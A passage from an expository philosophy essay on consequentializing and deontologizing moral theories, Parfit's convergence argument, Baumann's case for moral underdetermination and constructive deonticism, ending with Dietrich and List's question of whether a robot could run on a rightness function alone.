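- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A theory with such a ranking clearly meets the conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks world x at least as high as world y if x is right when only those two are available. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one world in each pair is right, so the ranking is complete.

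The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but x is wrong when the only alternative is z. When all three are available, dominance makes x wrong because z is present. If y were right, dominance would also make x wrong in the choice between x and y, but x is right there. So y is wrong. By the same reasoning, z is wrong too. Then no option is permissible, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

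Familiar theories violate each condition. A theory that forbids Jim to kill, whatever the captain will do, is not agent-neutral. A theory that forbids every violation of a right creates a dilemma whenever someone cannot avoid violating one.

Satisficing utilitarianism, which requires an option to have at least 0.8 times the welfare of every alternative, violates dominance. Suppose three options have total welfare of 80, 100 and 120. The option with 80 is wrong, because 0.8 × 120 is 96, while the option with 100 is permissible. If we replace the option with 120 by one with 60, the option with 80 becomes permissible, because 0.8 × 100 is 80. So the option with 80 is wrong in the first choice and permissible in the second, although the option with 100 is available in both. Sen's rule about slices of cake also violates dominance, and Brown notes that Portmore's theory with two rankings does too.

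Consequentializers can respond by changing the definition. Brown considers a ranking of pairs of worlds and agents, which can place the captain's massacre high for Jim and low for the captain. Many such rankings fit the same verdicts, since no one has to choose between an outcome for Jim and an outcome for the captain. Brown concludes that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. He does not call such theories incoherent, but says that under them different people ought to maximise different things. A consequentializer could accept that description and stop claiming that everyone ought to maximise the same good.

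Dreier responds that theories which allow dilemmas are implausible and so fall outside his thesis. Martin Peterson instead suggests a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is then wrong because some alternative outranks it. But the circle needs at least three options, unless two options can each outrank the other, and many dilemmas philosophers discuss have only two.

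### Redescribing the options

Agent neutrality and dominance constrain a theory only if the same worlds can appear in more than one choice. Brown ensures this by assuming that any agent could face any set of worlds, and admits this is unrealistic. Perhaps no two people could ever choose the same world, in which case agent neutrality would rule nothing out.

The broad notion of an outcome makes this problem hard to avoid. If an outcome includes everything that would be true, it includes who was choosing and what else they could have done. Producing 80 units of welfare when 120 were possible is then a different outcome from producing 80 when at most 100 were possible. If theorists describe every option this fully, no option appears in two choices, so agent neutrality and dominance hold for every theory. The ban on dilemmas remains a constraint, because a finite ranking always has something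 at the top.

Any theory without dilemmas is now easy to consequentialize by ranking the options it permits above those it forbids. As Dietrich and List observed, such a ranking merely restates the theory's verdicts. The same ranking works for every agent, so even Jim's case no longer requires relative value. Brown's demand for *exactly* one ranking still fails, because no one chooses between outcomes from different situations, so more than one ranking fits the theory's verdicts. But consequentializers who use relative value have already given up that demand.

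Like the artificial properties in Dietrich and List's framework, this method works equally well for absurd theories. It is also useless in new cases. To find out whether Jim may shoot when there are eleven captives, we would have to learn what the original theory permits before we could rank the options. We can use the ranking with −1 and −100 to get an answer for eleven captives, and for 101, without going back to the original theory, though those answers might differ from the theory's own.

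The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two procedures, one on each side of this divide. In the Footian Procedure, named after Philippa Foot, a theorist ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible ones. Where such a ranking is possible, it guarantees the same verdicts as the original theory in every possible world. In the Coherentist Procedure, the theorist also has independent views about which outcomes people ought to prefer, and revises these together with the verdicts until they fit. Suppose a theory says that a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but it seems that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she does not. The theorist has to give up one of these judgments, and if it is the verdict, the new theory no longer matches the old one. A ranking that draws on independent views about outcomes is therefore not guaranteed to produce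 an equivalent theory.

### Schroeder's objection to relative value

Mark Schroeder (2007) doubts that agent-relative value can make consequentialism attractive. Much of consequentialism's appeal comes from the thought that it can never be wrong to do what is best. In the ordinary sense of "best", it is better that one captive dies than that ten die, whoever is choosing. Consequentializers replace this with "best relative to Jim", which does not mean best *for* Jim, since it has nothing to do with his welfare. Schroeder argues that this notion is purely theoretical. If people have no grasp of it before they do moral theory, they cannot find it obvious that Jim may always do what is best relative to him. According to *Looking Back and Ahead*, the last chapter of Baumann's book on underdetermination, Schroeder thinks the notion of the good grew more complicated from Bentham to Mill to Moore,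 until consequentializers lost the simple idea that made the view appealing.

Michael Smith and Portmore reply that the notion is more familiar than it sounds, because what is best relative to Jim is what Jim has most reason to prefer. Dreier points out that it seems fitting for a parent to prefer her own child's safety to another child's, and for the other child's parent to prefer the opposite. Williams argued that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's. So perhaps Jim ought to prefer that he kill no one, even though a bystander ought to prefer that he shoot.

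This reply makes relative value intelligible, though it may not independently support the verdict about Jim. Most people would accept a parent's preference for her own child without first asking what she ought to do, but someone who thinks Jim should prefer ten deaths to one may think so only because they already believe he must not shoot.

Christopher Howard (2021) raises a related objection, using an example in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the reason not to kill is the value of the potential victim, and that consequentializers have to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the preference could itself derive from the respect you owe the victim. That position is consistent, but respect for the victim could explain the verdict directly, so it is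 unclear why the preference is needed.

These objections matter less to people who consequentialize for practical purposes. Seth Lazar (2017) puts his deontological theory into consequentialist form so that he can use decision theory to extend its verdicts to cases where the outcomes are uncertain. He can do this without believing that the ranking of outcomes explains why acts are right.

### Deontologizing

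The reverse project, *deontologizing*, starts from a consequentialist theory and builds a non-consequentialist one with the same verdicts. Paul Hurley (2013) takes up an idea from the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, that we can evaluate acts directly and not just by their outcomes. He turns a consequentialist's ranking of outcomes into a matching ranking of acts. If the original theory requires Jim to shoot because nine people will live, the new one requires it because shooting is the better act, whatever its outcome.

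Many deontologists would find this an odd version of their view, because they think of morality in terms of duties, not rankings. Benjamin Sachs has suggested a list of commands, one for each verdict. Kagan had dismissed a similar device as a "shopping list", and a command like "Jim must shoot this captive" is hard to recognise as a moral principle.

*Going Algorithmic* suggests two traditional ways to make the principles more general. The doctrine of double effect permits some harms that an agent foresees but does not intend, so a theory could forbid killing and still allow someone to save five people when one other person dies as a side effect. It would not permit Jim to kill the captive, because the killing would be his means of freeing the others. Ross's idea that duties can outweigh one another is more flexible. Jim has a duty not to kill and a duty to save lives, and a deontologizer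 can say that saving nine matters more here. But the deontologizer must then adjust the weights from case to case to match the consequentialist's verdicts, much as a consequentializer adjusts a ranking to match the deontologist's verdicts.

The new theory also needs an ultimate ground. Portmore shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that acts are right because they treat humanity as an end in itself, and that an act does this if and only if it gives everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total welfare. A contractualist could make a similar move with reasonable rejection. *Going Algorithmic* points out that only fairly unspecific principles can be adapted this way. If a theory says that acts are right because they benefit a particular chosen people, it cannot match utilitarianism's verdicts, which will sometimes require one of the chosen to suffer for the sake of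 others. The chapter is optimistic about deontologizing but leaves open whether the resulting theories would resemble real moral theories.

### Parfit's argument for convergence

Parfit tries to find the best version of each theory, rather than building a copy of one theory to fit another's verdicts. He then argues that all of these versions support the same principles. Disagreement worried him because he thought that if people equally well placed to judge would still disagree deeply about morality even in ideal conditions, we could not rationally believe that there were any moral truths. Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists seemed to disagree in this way, but Parfit argues that they are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

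He combines their principles into what he calls the Triple Theory. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, gives its full text. An act is wrong just when it is of a kind disallowed by some principle that meets all of these conditions:

- it is one of the principles that would make things go best if they were universal laws;
- it is one of the only principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws;
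- no one could reasonably reject it.

The conditions come from rule-consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism respectively. Parfit calls principles that meet the consequentialist condition *optimific*. The argument that all three conditions select the same principles, which Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, also sets out, runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the best version of Kantian ethics, people should follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
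2. People can rationally will something if they have sufficient reason to do so.
3. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go best, and so to will the optimific principles.
4. No one's other reasons, such as concern for themselves or their families, decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
5. Everyone could therefore rationally will the optimific principles.
6. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will.
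7. Kantian ethics therefore supports the same principles as rule-consequentialism.
8. The principles that only the Kantian test selects are very likely also the ones that no one could reasonably reject, so contractualism supports them too.

### The disputed steps

Critics such as Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya dispute Parfit's assumptions about how reasons weigh against each other. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one stranded swimmer or five others. The optimific principle presumably sends it to the five. Parfit's argument requires that the single swimmer could rationally will that everyone accept this principle, even though she will drown as a result. The argument allows that she could also rationally refuse, since the five lives might give her sufficient reason to accept the principle and her own life sufficient reason to reject it.

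That claim seems reasonable when there are five people on the other side. It is harder to accept when there are only two, or when the single swimmer is someone's child and we ask whether the parent could rationally will the principle. A parent who thinks her child's life gives her decisive reason to refuse does not seem mistaken about reasons. If she is right, not everyone could rationally will the optimific principle.

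Parfit also has to rule out all the other principles. A principle that sends the boat to the single swimmer is easy to exclude, because the five have both their own lives and the greater number of lives as reasons against it. A principle that gives each group a chance of rescue by lottery is harder to exclude, because some of the five might think that fairness to the single swimmer gives them sufficient reason to accept it. If everyone could rationally will the lottery as well, the Kantian test would no longer select only the optimific principles. Parfit could reply that fairness is part of what makes things go best, but then the lottery might itself be optimific, and whether it is depends on his theory of value.

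The step to contractualism is uncertain for another reason. Even if the single swimmer could rationally accept a principle that leaves her to drown, she might not be unreasonable to reject it, because people can have sufficient reason to make a sacrifice without being unreasonable if they refuse. Parfit claims only that the two tests very likely agree.

Other critics deny that Parfit's versions of the theories belong to the traditions they are meant to represent. Scanlon, whose contractualism Parfit adapts, objects that Parfit's Kantian theory is not really Kantian. Parfit starts with reasons and uses them to determine what people can rationally will, whereas Kant starts with rationality and derives reasons from it. Herman finds the combined theory strongly consequentialist in character. Charles Larmore thinks the Kantian part of the combined theory has priority, while Scanlon thinks the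 contractualist part does.

Parfit can reply that he wanted the best versions of the theories, not an accurate interpretation of Kant, and that a tradition can improve on its founder. This is a fair answer to the charge of misreading, but it means the argument shows at most that three theories agree after Parfit has revised them. A Kantian who rejects his revisions has no reason to expect agreement with consequentialists. The argument also doesn't cover act-consequentialism, which Parfit ultimately rejects.

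### Baumann's dilemma

Baumann is willing to grant that the convergence argument works, but he argues that it would still not give Parfit what he wanted, because it is unclear whether Parfit ends up with three theories or one.

Suppose there are still three theories, whose supporters agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about what makes them wrong. Parfit holds that we should not keep our beliefs when equally reliable people disagree with us and we have no reason to think they are more likely to be mistaken. It seems, then, that all three groups should give up their explanations. In a passage that Baumann discusses, Parfit says that disagreements about why acts are wrong do not directly challenge our ability to recognise some moral truths. Baumann considers this ad hoc, because Parfit doesn't explain why disagreement about explanations is so much less worrying than disagreement about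 verdicts.

Suppose instead that only the Triple Theory is left. Parfit describes it as "only one-third Consequentialist". Its principles are the ones consequentialists think people should follow, but its reasons for following them are different. Baumann replies that a theory without a consequentialist explanation is not consequentialist at all. Consequentialists and at least one of the other groups would have to abandon their central claims. This would be a victory for one side or for a new theory, rather than the reconciliation Parfit had hoped for.

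Parfit might try to avoid the dilemma by saying that each tradition supplies part of the explanation. An act would then be wrong partly because it violates an optimific principle, partly because it violates one that everyone could rationally will, and partly because it violates one that no one could reasonably reject. Baumann answers that each tradition selects the full set of principles by itself, so the explanations would compete rather than combine. He also doubts that Parfit meant this, given what Parfit says about consequentialism. The dilemma is a serious problem for Parfit's hope of reconciling the traditions, but it does not show that their verdicts differ.

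### How much agreement there is

Consequentializing matches a theory with a consequentialist counterpart built to give the same verdicts. If the theorist describes outcomes fully enough and derives their ranking from the original theory's verdicts, the two match in every possible case, provided that the original theory has no dilemmas. If the ranking has to make sense independently of those verdicts, the match is secure only for cases that someone has checked. Deontologizing does the same in the other direction, though philosophers have worked it out in less detail. Neither project brings the original theories into agreement. A utilitarian and a traditional Kantian can each have a perfect counterpart in the other's tradition and still disagree about whether Jim may shoot.

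Parfit's conclusion would be more surprising, since he argues for agreement between theories that people might accept on other grounds. Baumann reads him as claiming that the theories agree in every possible world, although Parfit does not say so. But the agreement covers only his versions of three theories. An act-consequentialist would still tell Dana to break her promise to Leo if a volunteer shift would do slightly more good. Parfit's argument also depends on disputed claims about reasons, and he gives no complete list of the principles on which the theories agree, so no one can test his conclusion by checking what each principle implies.

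In *Looking Back and Ahead*, Baumann offers a historical explanation of why theories with different foundations might reach the same verdicts. For decades, philosophers have revised their theories in response to each other's counterexamples. Many also use the method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, and this discourages them from departing too far from common opinion. If Baumann is right, theories should agree most in the cases that philosophers have argued about most. There has been no such pressure on them to agree in cases that no one has considered.

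## Whether theories with the same verdicts are different theories

If two moral theories give the same verdict in every possible case, perhaps they don't disagree. Two forecasters don't disagree when one predicts a high of 20 degrees Celsius and the other predicts 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because those are the same temperature.

On the *notational-variant* reading, theories with the same verdicts are one theory in two vocabularies. James Dreier comes close to this view, arguing that the notion of a good outcome is closely tied to what people should do, so a difference between theories that never affects what anyone should do is not a real disagreement. On the *conciliatory* reading, which Parfit favoured, the theories are parts of a single larger theory. On the *underdetermination* reading, they are rivals, and at most one of them is right about what makes acts right, but we can't tell which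 from their verdicts. Dietrich and List proposed this reading almost in passing, and Baumann (2025) made it the central idea of a book.

The readings differ over whether any question remains once we know all the verdicts. None remains if theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, but if they are rivals, we still don't know which is correct, and perhaps have no way to find out.

### Duhem and Quine on scientific theories

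*Underdetermination in Science*, the first chapter of Baumann's book, illustrates the basic structure of underdetermination with a person who comes home and finds the balcony door open. They may have forgotten to close it, the wind may have forced it open, or their partner may have come home early. These explanations conflict, but each would lead us to expect an open door, so we can't tell from the open door alone which is correct. Asking the partner would probably settle the matter. The philosophically interesting cases are those in which two theories make the same predictions about everything observable, so that no further observation could help.

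The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the first extensive treatment of the problem in 1906. When a prediction fails, he argued, physicists learn only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The error could lie in the hypothesis they meant to test or in their theories about how their instruments work. An experiment also cannot prove a theory by refuting its competitors, because physicists can never be sure that they have thought of them all. One of Duhem's examples was the long dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves.

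Duhem had argued mainly about physics, but W. V. O. Quine's argument in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) applies to all knowledge. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is near the edge, and the laws of logic are near the centre. He thought we could keep any belief, whatever we observed, by changing enough of the others, or even by dismissing the observation as a hallucination.

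The two men also drew different conclusions. Duhem decided that physics should aim only to classify experimental laws in an economical system, and not to explain what we observe by describing hidden causes. Quine wrote that "to call a posit a posit is not to patronize it," and he continued to believe in the particles that physicists posit.

Baumann's *Skeptical Repercussions* describes how Quine later tried to remove the conflict between empirically equivalent theories. Suppose someone takes a physics textbook and swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new book states that electrons are larger than molecules, which contradicts the old one. But nobody would think its author had found a rival theory, because the author is using "electron" to mean what everyone else means by "molecule". Quine proposed treating any two empirically equivalent theories this way. If no observation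 bears on the sentences they disagree about, we may take the disputed terms to stand for different concepts in each theory and rename them, which removes the contradiction.

### One theory in two vocabularies, or one theory in three parts

Baumann points out that Dreier's treatment of moral theories has the same structure as Quine's proposal, but puts guidance about action where Quine's has observation. He objects that the proposal works less well in ethics. Nobody has a grasp of electrons apart from physics, so physicists who use the word differently may be talking about different things. But people understand what a good outcome is before they encounter any moral theory. Suppose a consequentializer says that Jim must not shoot because the outcome of shooting would be worse. A Kantian who agrees that Jim must not shoot will still deny that the outcome would be worse, since one captive would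 die if he shot and all of them would die if he didn't. They seem to mean the same thing by "worse" and to disagree about whether it applies.

This reply works better against some rewritten theories than others. Most consequentializers would say only that the outcome is worse *relative to Jim*. If Mark Schroeder is right that this notion is purely theoretical, then the phrase is like "electron", a term whose meaning comes entirely from its place in a theory, and Dreier can rename it without changing what the theory claims. If the phrase instead means that Jim has most reason to prefer the other outcome, as Portmore and Michael Smith think, then the rewritten theory makes a claim about Jim's reasons that a Kantian could reject. So it is hard to object both that relative value is an empty notion and that theories that use it give a false explanation.

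Dreier concedes that his claim that only verdicts matter is more controversial than the claim that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent. Baumann, in an article that preceded the book, adds two general reasons for treating equivalent theories as rivals. The first is that most ethicists want a theory to explain verdicts as well as deliver them. The second is that the underdetermination reading would explain why most philosophers have long regarded the main traditions as opposed. This reason is weaker, since most of those philosophers also thought that the traditions gave conflicting verdicts.

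Parfit's conciliatory reading faces a dilemma that Baumann raised for the Triple Theory. Either the theory's three explanations compete, or they reduce to one. But explanations at different levels need not compete. A psychologist and a physiologist, for example, can both explain why someone flinched. Parfit's convergence argument suggests that moral explanations might form layers too. The fact that a principle would make things go best gives everyone sufficient reason to will it, and acts are wrong when they violate principles that everyone could rationally will.

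Here consequentialism would supply one step of the explanation and Kantian ethics the next. A rule-consequentialist would reply that the Kantian step is unnecessary, because violating the best principles is wrong whether or not everyone could will them. A Kantian would disagree, since on their view the Kantian step is what makes the act wrong. Including both steps would therefore not resolve their disagreement about what ultimately makes the act wrong.

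### How far the analogy with science goes

*Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the introduction to the first part of Baumann's book, compares empirical data to our considered judgments about particular cases. The full comparison looks roughly like this:

| Role | In science | In ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Observations | Considered judgments about cases |
| What a theory implies | Predictions | Verdicts |
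| What it posits to explain them | Unobservable entities, such as electrons | Ultimate grounds, such as total welfare |
| Assumptions that can take the blame | Theories about instruments | Theories about which outcomes are good |

The last row explains why consequentialism is so flexible. A consequentialist who gets an unwelcome verdict about Jim can keep the principle that people should do what is best and revise the account of what is best, just as a physicist whose prediction fails can keep the hypothesis and blame the instruments.

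The comparison is weakest when it comes to data. Physicists can check their predictions against observations, but some philosophers doubt that intuitions about cases are evidence of anything. Baumann suggests that we can avoid this dispute by asking only whether one class of claims determines another. Verdicts do not determine reasons, whatever the status of intuitions. That is enough for Dietrich and List's formal result, but to decide whether to believe either theory, we need to know whether the verdicts are correct.

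Moral philosophers are also much more willing than physicists to reject data that do not fit. A utilitarian who is told that it seems wrong for Jim to shoot can answer that this intuition is mistaken. On Quine's view, a physicist could similarly dismiss an observation as a hallucination, but physicists rarely do. Two moral theories might each fit all the judgments that their own defenders accept and still give different verdicts, which would be an ordinary disagreement rather than underdetermination.

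There is another problem with comparing ultimate grounds to unobservable entities. What counts as observable depends on human senses and instruments, but we have no moral sense organ that can detect wrongness and not what makes an act wrong. Someone who sees a man kick a dog seems to judge, at the same time, that the kick is wrong and that it is wrong because it hurts the dog.

The dog's pain is an intermediate reason, though, and a utilitarian and a contractualist can both accept it. Perhaps only ultimate grounds are like electrons, which we can't observe, and intermediate reasons are like the things we can. Baumann sometimes writes about "ultimate" right-makers and sometimes about moral explanation in general, which are quite different. Someone can be unsure whether welfare or reasonable rejection is fundamental without doubting that the dog's pain counts against kicking it.

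Scientific and moral theories also differ in scope. A theory in biology covers part of biology, while the main moral theories are supposed to cover every case that has a correct verdict. A sceptic about ethics therefore needs only one good rival to the best moral theory, whereas a sceptic about science has to find rivals for many theories.

### The sceptical argument

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths, and most of them also believe that we can know some of these truths. Disagreement has long been a problem for them, and Parfit hoped that convergence would remove it. Baumann argues that convergence creates a new problem. His argument, which he adapts from the philosophy of science, has three premises:

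1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that give the same verdicts.
2. Some of those rivals are just as believable.
3. When we face two equally believable rivals, we should withhold belief from both.

We should therefore withhold belief in even our best moral theories.

The first premise is easy to establish if any rival counts. Philosophers of science have devised ways to construct, for any theory, a rival that makes the same predictions. One way is to assert that everything the theory predicts will happen but that the theory is false. Similarly, "utilitarianism always gives the right verdict, but it is false" is a rival with the same verdicts as utilitarianism, though nobody would give up utilitarianism because of it.

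Consequentializing produces more serious theories than this, but it has attracted similar suspicion. Robert Nozick called an early version "gimmicky". According to *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of the book, the most important charge is that the new theories are parasitic, because they take all their verdicts from the theory they copy. Paul Hurley calls the ranking of outcomes in such a theory "an explanatory fifth wheel". The chapter replies that consequentializers need the original theory only to find out which verdicts to match, and that they could have reached the same ranking independently, by the Coherentist Procedure.

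The sceptic needs a single pair of theories that satisfies both premises. If a theorist derives the ranking from the original theory's verdicts, the first premise is guaranteed, but the second is hard to believe. If the ranking has independent support, the second premise is more plausible, but somebody then has to show that the two theories are equivalent.

Parfit's theories are the best candidates because he developed and defended them in detail and did not design them as copies. Baumann says that if Parfit has identified the best theories, and they are equally believable, their convergence would establish both premises, but he admits that this is "a big if". *Going Algorithmic* acknowledges that many philosophers do not accept that Parfit's theories converge.

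### What else might break the tie

Biologists are not worried that creationists can make their theory fit all the available evidence. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argues that fitting the data is only one of the standards scientists use. They also prefer theories that are simple and do not rely on assumptions added only to make them fit. Kepler's elliptical orbits, for example, gave a much simpler account of the planets than the older system of circles upon circles. If moral theories differ in similar ways, two of them could give the same verdicts without being equally believable.

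Baumann considers two answers. The bolder one, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that simplicity makes a theory more convenient but no more likely to be true. Baumann thinks sceptics about ethics usually need only the more modest answer, that theoretical virtues count but do not all favour the same theory. Consequentialists can point to the appealing idea that it is never wrong to do what is best. Their opponents can reply that non-consequentialist theories need not settle what is good before settling what is right. No one has a way to weigh these advantages against each other.

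This may well be true of some pairs of theories, but it does not show that the best theory has an equal. A theory whose ranking of outcomes comes entirely from another theory's verdicts explains less than the original and has no obvious compensating advantage. Baumann also observes that consequentialists have long claimed their theory is simpler without persuading their rivals, and takes this as some evidence that simplicity is not a guide to moral truth. But moral philosophers seldom give up their theories in response to counterexamples either, and nobody infers from this that verdicts are irrelevant.

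**New cases.** Many ties between scientific theories have been temporary. Before scientists discovered the bacterium that causes cholera, the evidence fitted both the germ theory and the theory that people caught the disease by inhaling particles of decomposing matter. Baumann argues that a tie in ethics would be permanent, because moral theories cover past, future and imaginary cases. If two theories agree about all of these, no new case can separate them.

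That follows from the definition of deontic equivalence, but it is hard to know that two theories are equivalent, because philosophers have compared them only in the cases they have thought of. A new case could show that the theories were never equivalent. A new argument could also give a reason to prefer one theory, by showing that the other's explanation is incoherent or depends on a false claim about rationality. *Looking Back and Ahead* leaves open whether moral underdetermination is timeless or reflects the present state of moral theory.

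**Judgments about blame and regret.** People judge more than whether an act is permissible. Suppose Dana breaks her promise to visit Leo to do a volunteer shift, and the shift does slightly less good than the visit would have. An act-consequentialist and a Kantian will agree that she acted wrongly. The consequentialist may call it a minor wrong, because little was lost, while the Kantian may think it serious, because she gave her word. They may also disagree about how much she ought to regret it. A rightness function contains none of this. If our judgments about the seriousness of a wrong are reliable, they could favour one of two theories with the same verdicts.

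Apologies are limited evidence of whether theories with the same verdicts are different theories. Apologising is an act, so whether Dana owes Leo an apology is a question about what she ought to do. Theories that agree in every case therefore agree on this too, though they may differ on what she is apologising for.

A consequentializer could try to match the additional judgments too. If the original theory treats one wrong as worse than another, the new theory can rank the outcome of the worse wrong lower. But a rival with the same verdicts cannot match every judgment about *why* an act is wrong, because the two theories give different reasons. A theory seems worse for giving the wrong reason, even if its verdict is right. Christopher Howard's complaint about clean hands was of this kind.

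In a footnote, Baumann mentions a similar point from a referee, that ethicists, unlike philosophers of science, often reject a theory because they find its reasons implausible in themselves. Baumann writes that this does not affect his general point, but it does seem to affect the second premise, because two theories are not equally believable if one's explanation is less plausible than the other's.

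In *Skeptical Repercussions*, he gives a fuller reply to people who claim to know directly which explanation is correct. They would have to claim this even though equally capable philosophers disagree, their explanation has no overall advantage in theoretical virtues such as simplicity, and no verdict could ever count against it. He calls this "a bridge too far". That seems fair when the claim is that reasonable rejection is the ultimate ground of all morality, but much less fair when it is that torture is wrong partly because it hurts, which is about as certain as the verdict that torture is wrong. Judgments like this count against any theory that makes the victim's pain irrelevant. They are less likely to decide between contractualism and rule-consequentialism, since both can treat pain as an intermediate reason.

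### Whether to withhold belief

Even if two theories really are tied, a realist can insist that one of them is true and accept that we may never know which. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the universe is odd or even, but most people think it must be one or the other.

Baumann replies that ethics is more like knowing what a word means than like counting stars. It is hard to believe that a word has a correct meaning its speakers could never discover. Following the philosopher Crispin Wright, he argues that when scientists cannot discover something, there is usually an explanation, such as that the stars are too far away or the instruments are not good enough. Moral explanations concern our everyday lives, and we face no comparable obstacle to discovering them. A realist who says that the ultimate ground is permanently hidden should be able to explain why we cannot discover it.

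The demand is reasonable, but realists may be able to resist it by comparing ethics to mathematics. Many people think that every statement about the whole numbers is either true or false, even if nobody could ever prove which. Distance and poor instruments would not explain why such a truth stayed hidden. Realists who think ethics is similar to mathematics, as Parfit did, have less reason to be embarrassed by a hidden moral truth.

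The third premise also depends on how people should respond to disagreement. *Conciliationists* think we should withhold belief when people who are as well informed and reliable as we are disagree with us, while *steadfasters* think we may keep our view. Some philosophers add that morality requires us to make up our own minds. Baumann replies that this is more plausible for beliefs about what to do than for beliefs about why we should do it. Someone who gives up contractualism because other philosophers reject it can still decide for themselves whether to keep a promise.

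A person could also reasonably think that one theory is somewhat more likely than the others without believing it outright. This would be consistent with the sceptical conclusion as stated, though it is much milder than the word "scepticism" suggests. Baumann finds it obvious that nobody should respond to this disagreement by becoming, say, 30 per cent Kantian and 25 per cent consequentialist, but he says little to support this.

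### Correct verdicts without ultimate grounds

If the argument succeeds, we should withhold belief in moral theories' explanations, but it does not directly threaten their verdicts. Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, calls the resulting position *constructive deonticism* and models it on van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims only at theories that are correct about what we can observe. For van Fraassen, a claim about electrons means what it appears to mean and is either true or false, but a scientist who accepts a theory about electrons need only believe what it implies about observable things.

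Accepting a theory also involves committing to work with it, and people can choose which theory to work with on practical grounds. Engineers still use Newton's physics, which they know is strictly false, because it is simpler and accurate enough for bridges.

Constructive deonticists likewise hold that moral theories should give the right verdicts, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it does. Baumann imagines a lawyer who campaigns to have some human need recognised as a human right. The lawyer may have excellent reasons to argue in terms of rights, because an effective legal system already protects human rights. The lawyer should believe that the need deserves protection, but can remain agnostic about whether human rights really exist.

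Jussi Suikkanen had already defended a similar practical attitude to moral theories in 2021. He recommends consequentialism for thinking about climate change, because it can handle large numbers of people and uncertain outcomes, and contractualism for small-scale questions about broken promises. He thinks each framework could in principle reproduce the other's verdicts. But someone who switches between them has to use versions that people have already worked out. If those versions disagree about a carbon tax, someone who picks the more convenient one also picks its verdict on the tax.

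Suikkanen also wrote the endorsement on the publisher's page for Baumann's book, published in March 2025. He calls it "the first systematic treatment" of the discovery that traditional ethical theories are flexible enough to agree on most things. The endorsement is not a critical review, and Suikkanen's views are close to the book's. Baumann is more cautious. In *Skepticism and a New Metaethical Position*, the introduction to the book's last part, he warns that the chapters on scepticism are much more speculative than the earlier ones and says he remains torn about whether to accept constructive deonticism.

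Whether constructive deonticism counts as realism depends on what realists want. Philosophers of science classify van Fraassen as an anti-realist because he withholds belief in unobservable entities. In ethics, realists have traditionally had to claim only that we can know some moral truths. Constructive deonticists accept this, unlike *error theorists*, who think that ordinary moral claims rest on a mistake and are all false. But Baumann suspects that most realists would be disappointed to know what is right and never know why, and he is inclined to call the position anti-realist.

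### Whether the doubt spreads to verdicts

Constructive deonticism must clearly distinguish verdicts from explanations. Derek Baker, who also takes a practical view of moral explanation, argues that we explain why lying is wrong by placing it under a more general principle, for instance that it is wrong to treat people as mere means. But that principle is itself a claim about which acts are wrong. If explanations are only general verdicts, nobody can doubt all the explanations while trusting all the verdicts. Baumann replies that constructive deonticists must insist that explanations do more than generalise, and he leaves them to show how.

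A more serious objection is that doubts about explanations may undermine the verdicts too. Many people think a judgment about a case is justified only if a plausible principle supports it. If we should not believe any of the principles, the verdicts lose that support, and constructive deonticists may have to admit they do not know what is right either.

The sceptic treated verdicts as evidence and concluded that they could not settle which theory is true. Using that conclusion to reject verdicts as evidence would be circular and would undermine the sceptic's own argument. Baumann thinks the best response is that our verdicts have some justification that does not depend on any theory. This is plausible for the verdict that it is wrong to torture people for fun, but less plausible for hard or unfamiliar cases, where people turn to principles because they do not trust their first reaction.

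Agreement between theories might help with those cases, but Baumann denies this because the theories conflict, so they cannot all be true, and support from a false theory is worth nothing. He also dismisses the suggestion that we could simply believe that one or another of them is true, which he compares to telling a sixteenth-century astronomer that either the earth or the sun is at the centre of the solar system.

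An astronomer who wanted an explanation would have found that useless, but a navigator who wanted to know where Mars would appear could have relied on a prediction that both systems made, provided that one of them was right. Similarly, someone who is confident that the true moral theory is among those that agree can accept their shared verdict without knowing which theory is true. How much this helps depends on how justified that confidence is. Duhem warned that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every alternative, and the same is true of moral philosophers. It also matters why the theories agree. A consequentialist theory built to copy a Kantian one adds almost no support for their shared verdicts, because anyone who doubts the Kantian verdicts has the same reason to doubt the copy.

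## What a machine can learn from verdicts alone

In November 2017, Dietrich and List presented their framework at a meeting on verifying and validating autonomous systems. After defining rightness functions but before discussing reasons, they asked whether we could "simply tell the robot the rightness function which he then executes, full stop". Such a robot would have a correct verdict for every situation but couldn't explain why any verdict was correct.

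### A complete rightness function as a design

The robot would identify its context K, find R(K), and do one of the acts in R(K). If the function were correct, the robot would never act wrongly when a permissible option was available, so adding reasons could not prevent any further wrong acts. The function would also cover explanations, since answering a question is an act. If Walter asked the robot why it was leaving, R(K) would contain the replies it may give.

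If R(K) contains both bringing tea and bringing coffee, the robot still needs a way to pick one, though a coin toss would do. If R(K) is empty, designers would probably want the robot to do whatever is least wrong, but a rightness function doesn't specify which action that is.

The larger problem is that nobody can write the function down. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts can describe any context, such as whether the patient is awake and whether anyone has made a promise. That gives 2³⁰ contexts, more than a billion. Someone who judged one context every second without stopping would finish in about 34 years. With 40 facts it would take almost 35,000 years, and real situations differ in many more than 40 ways.

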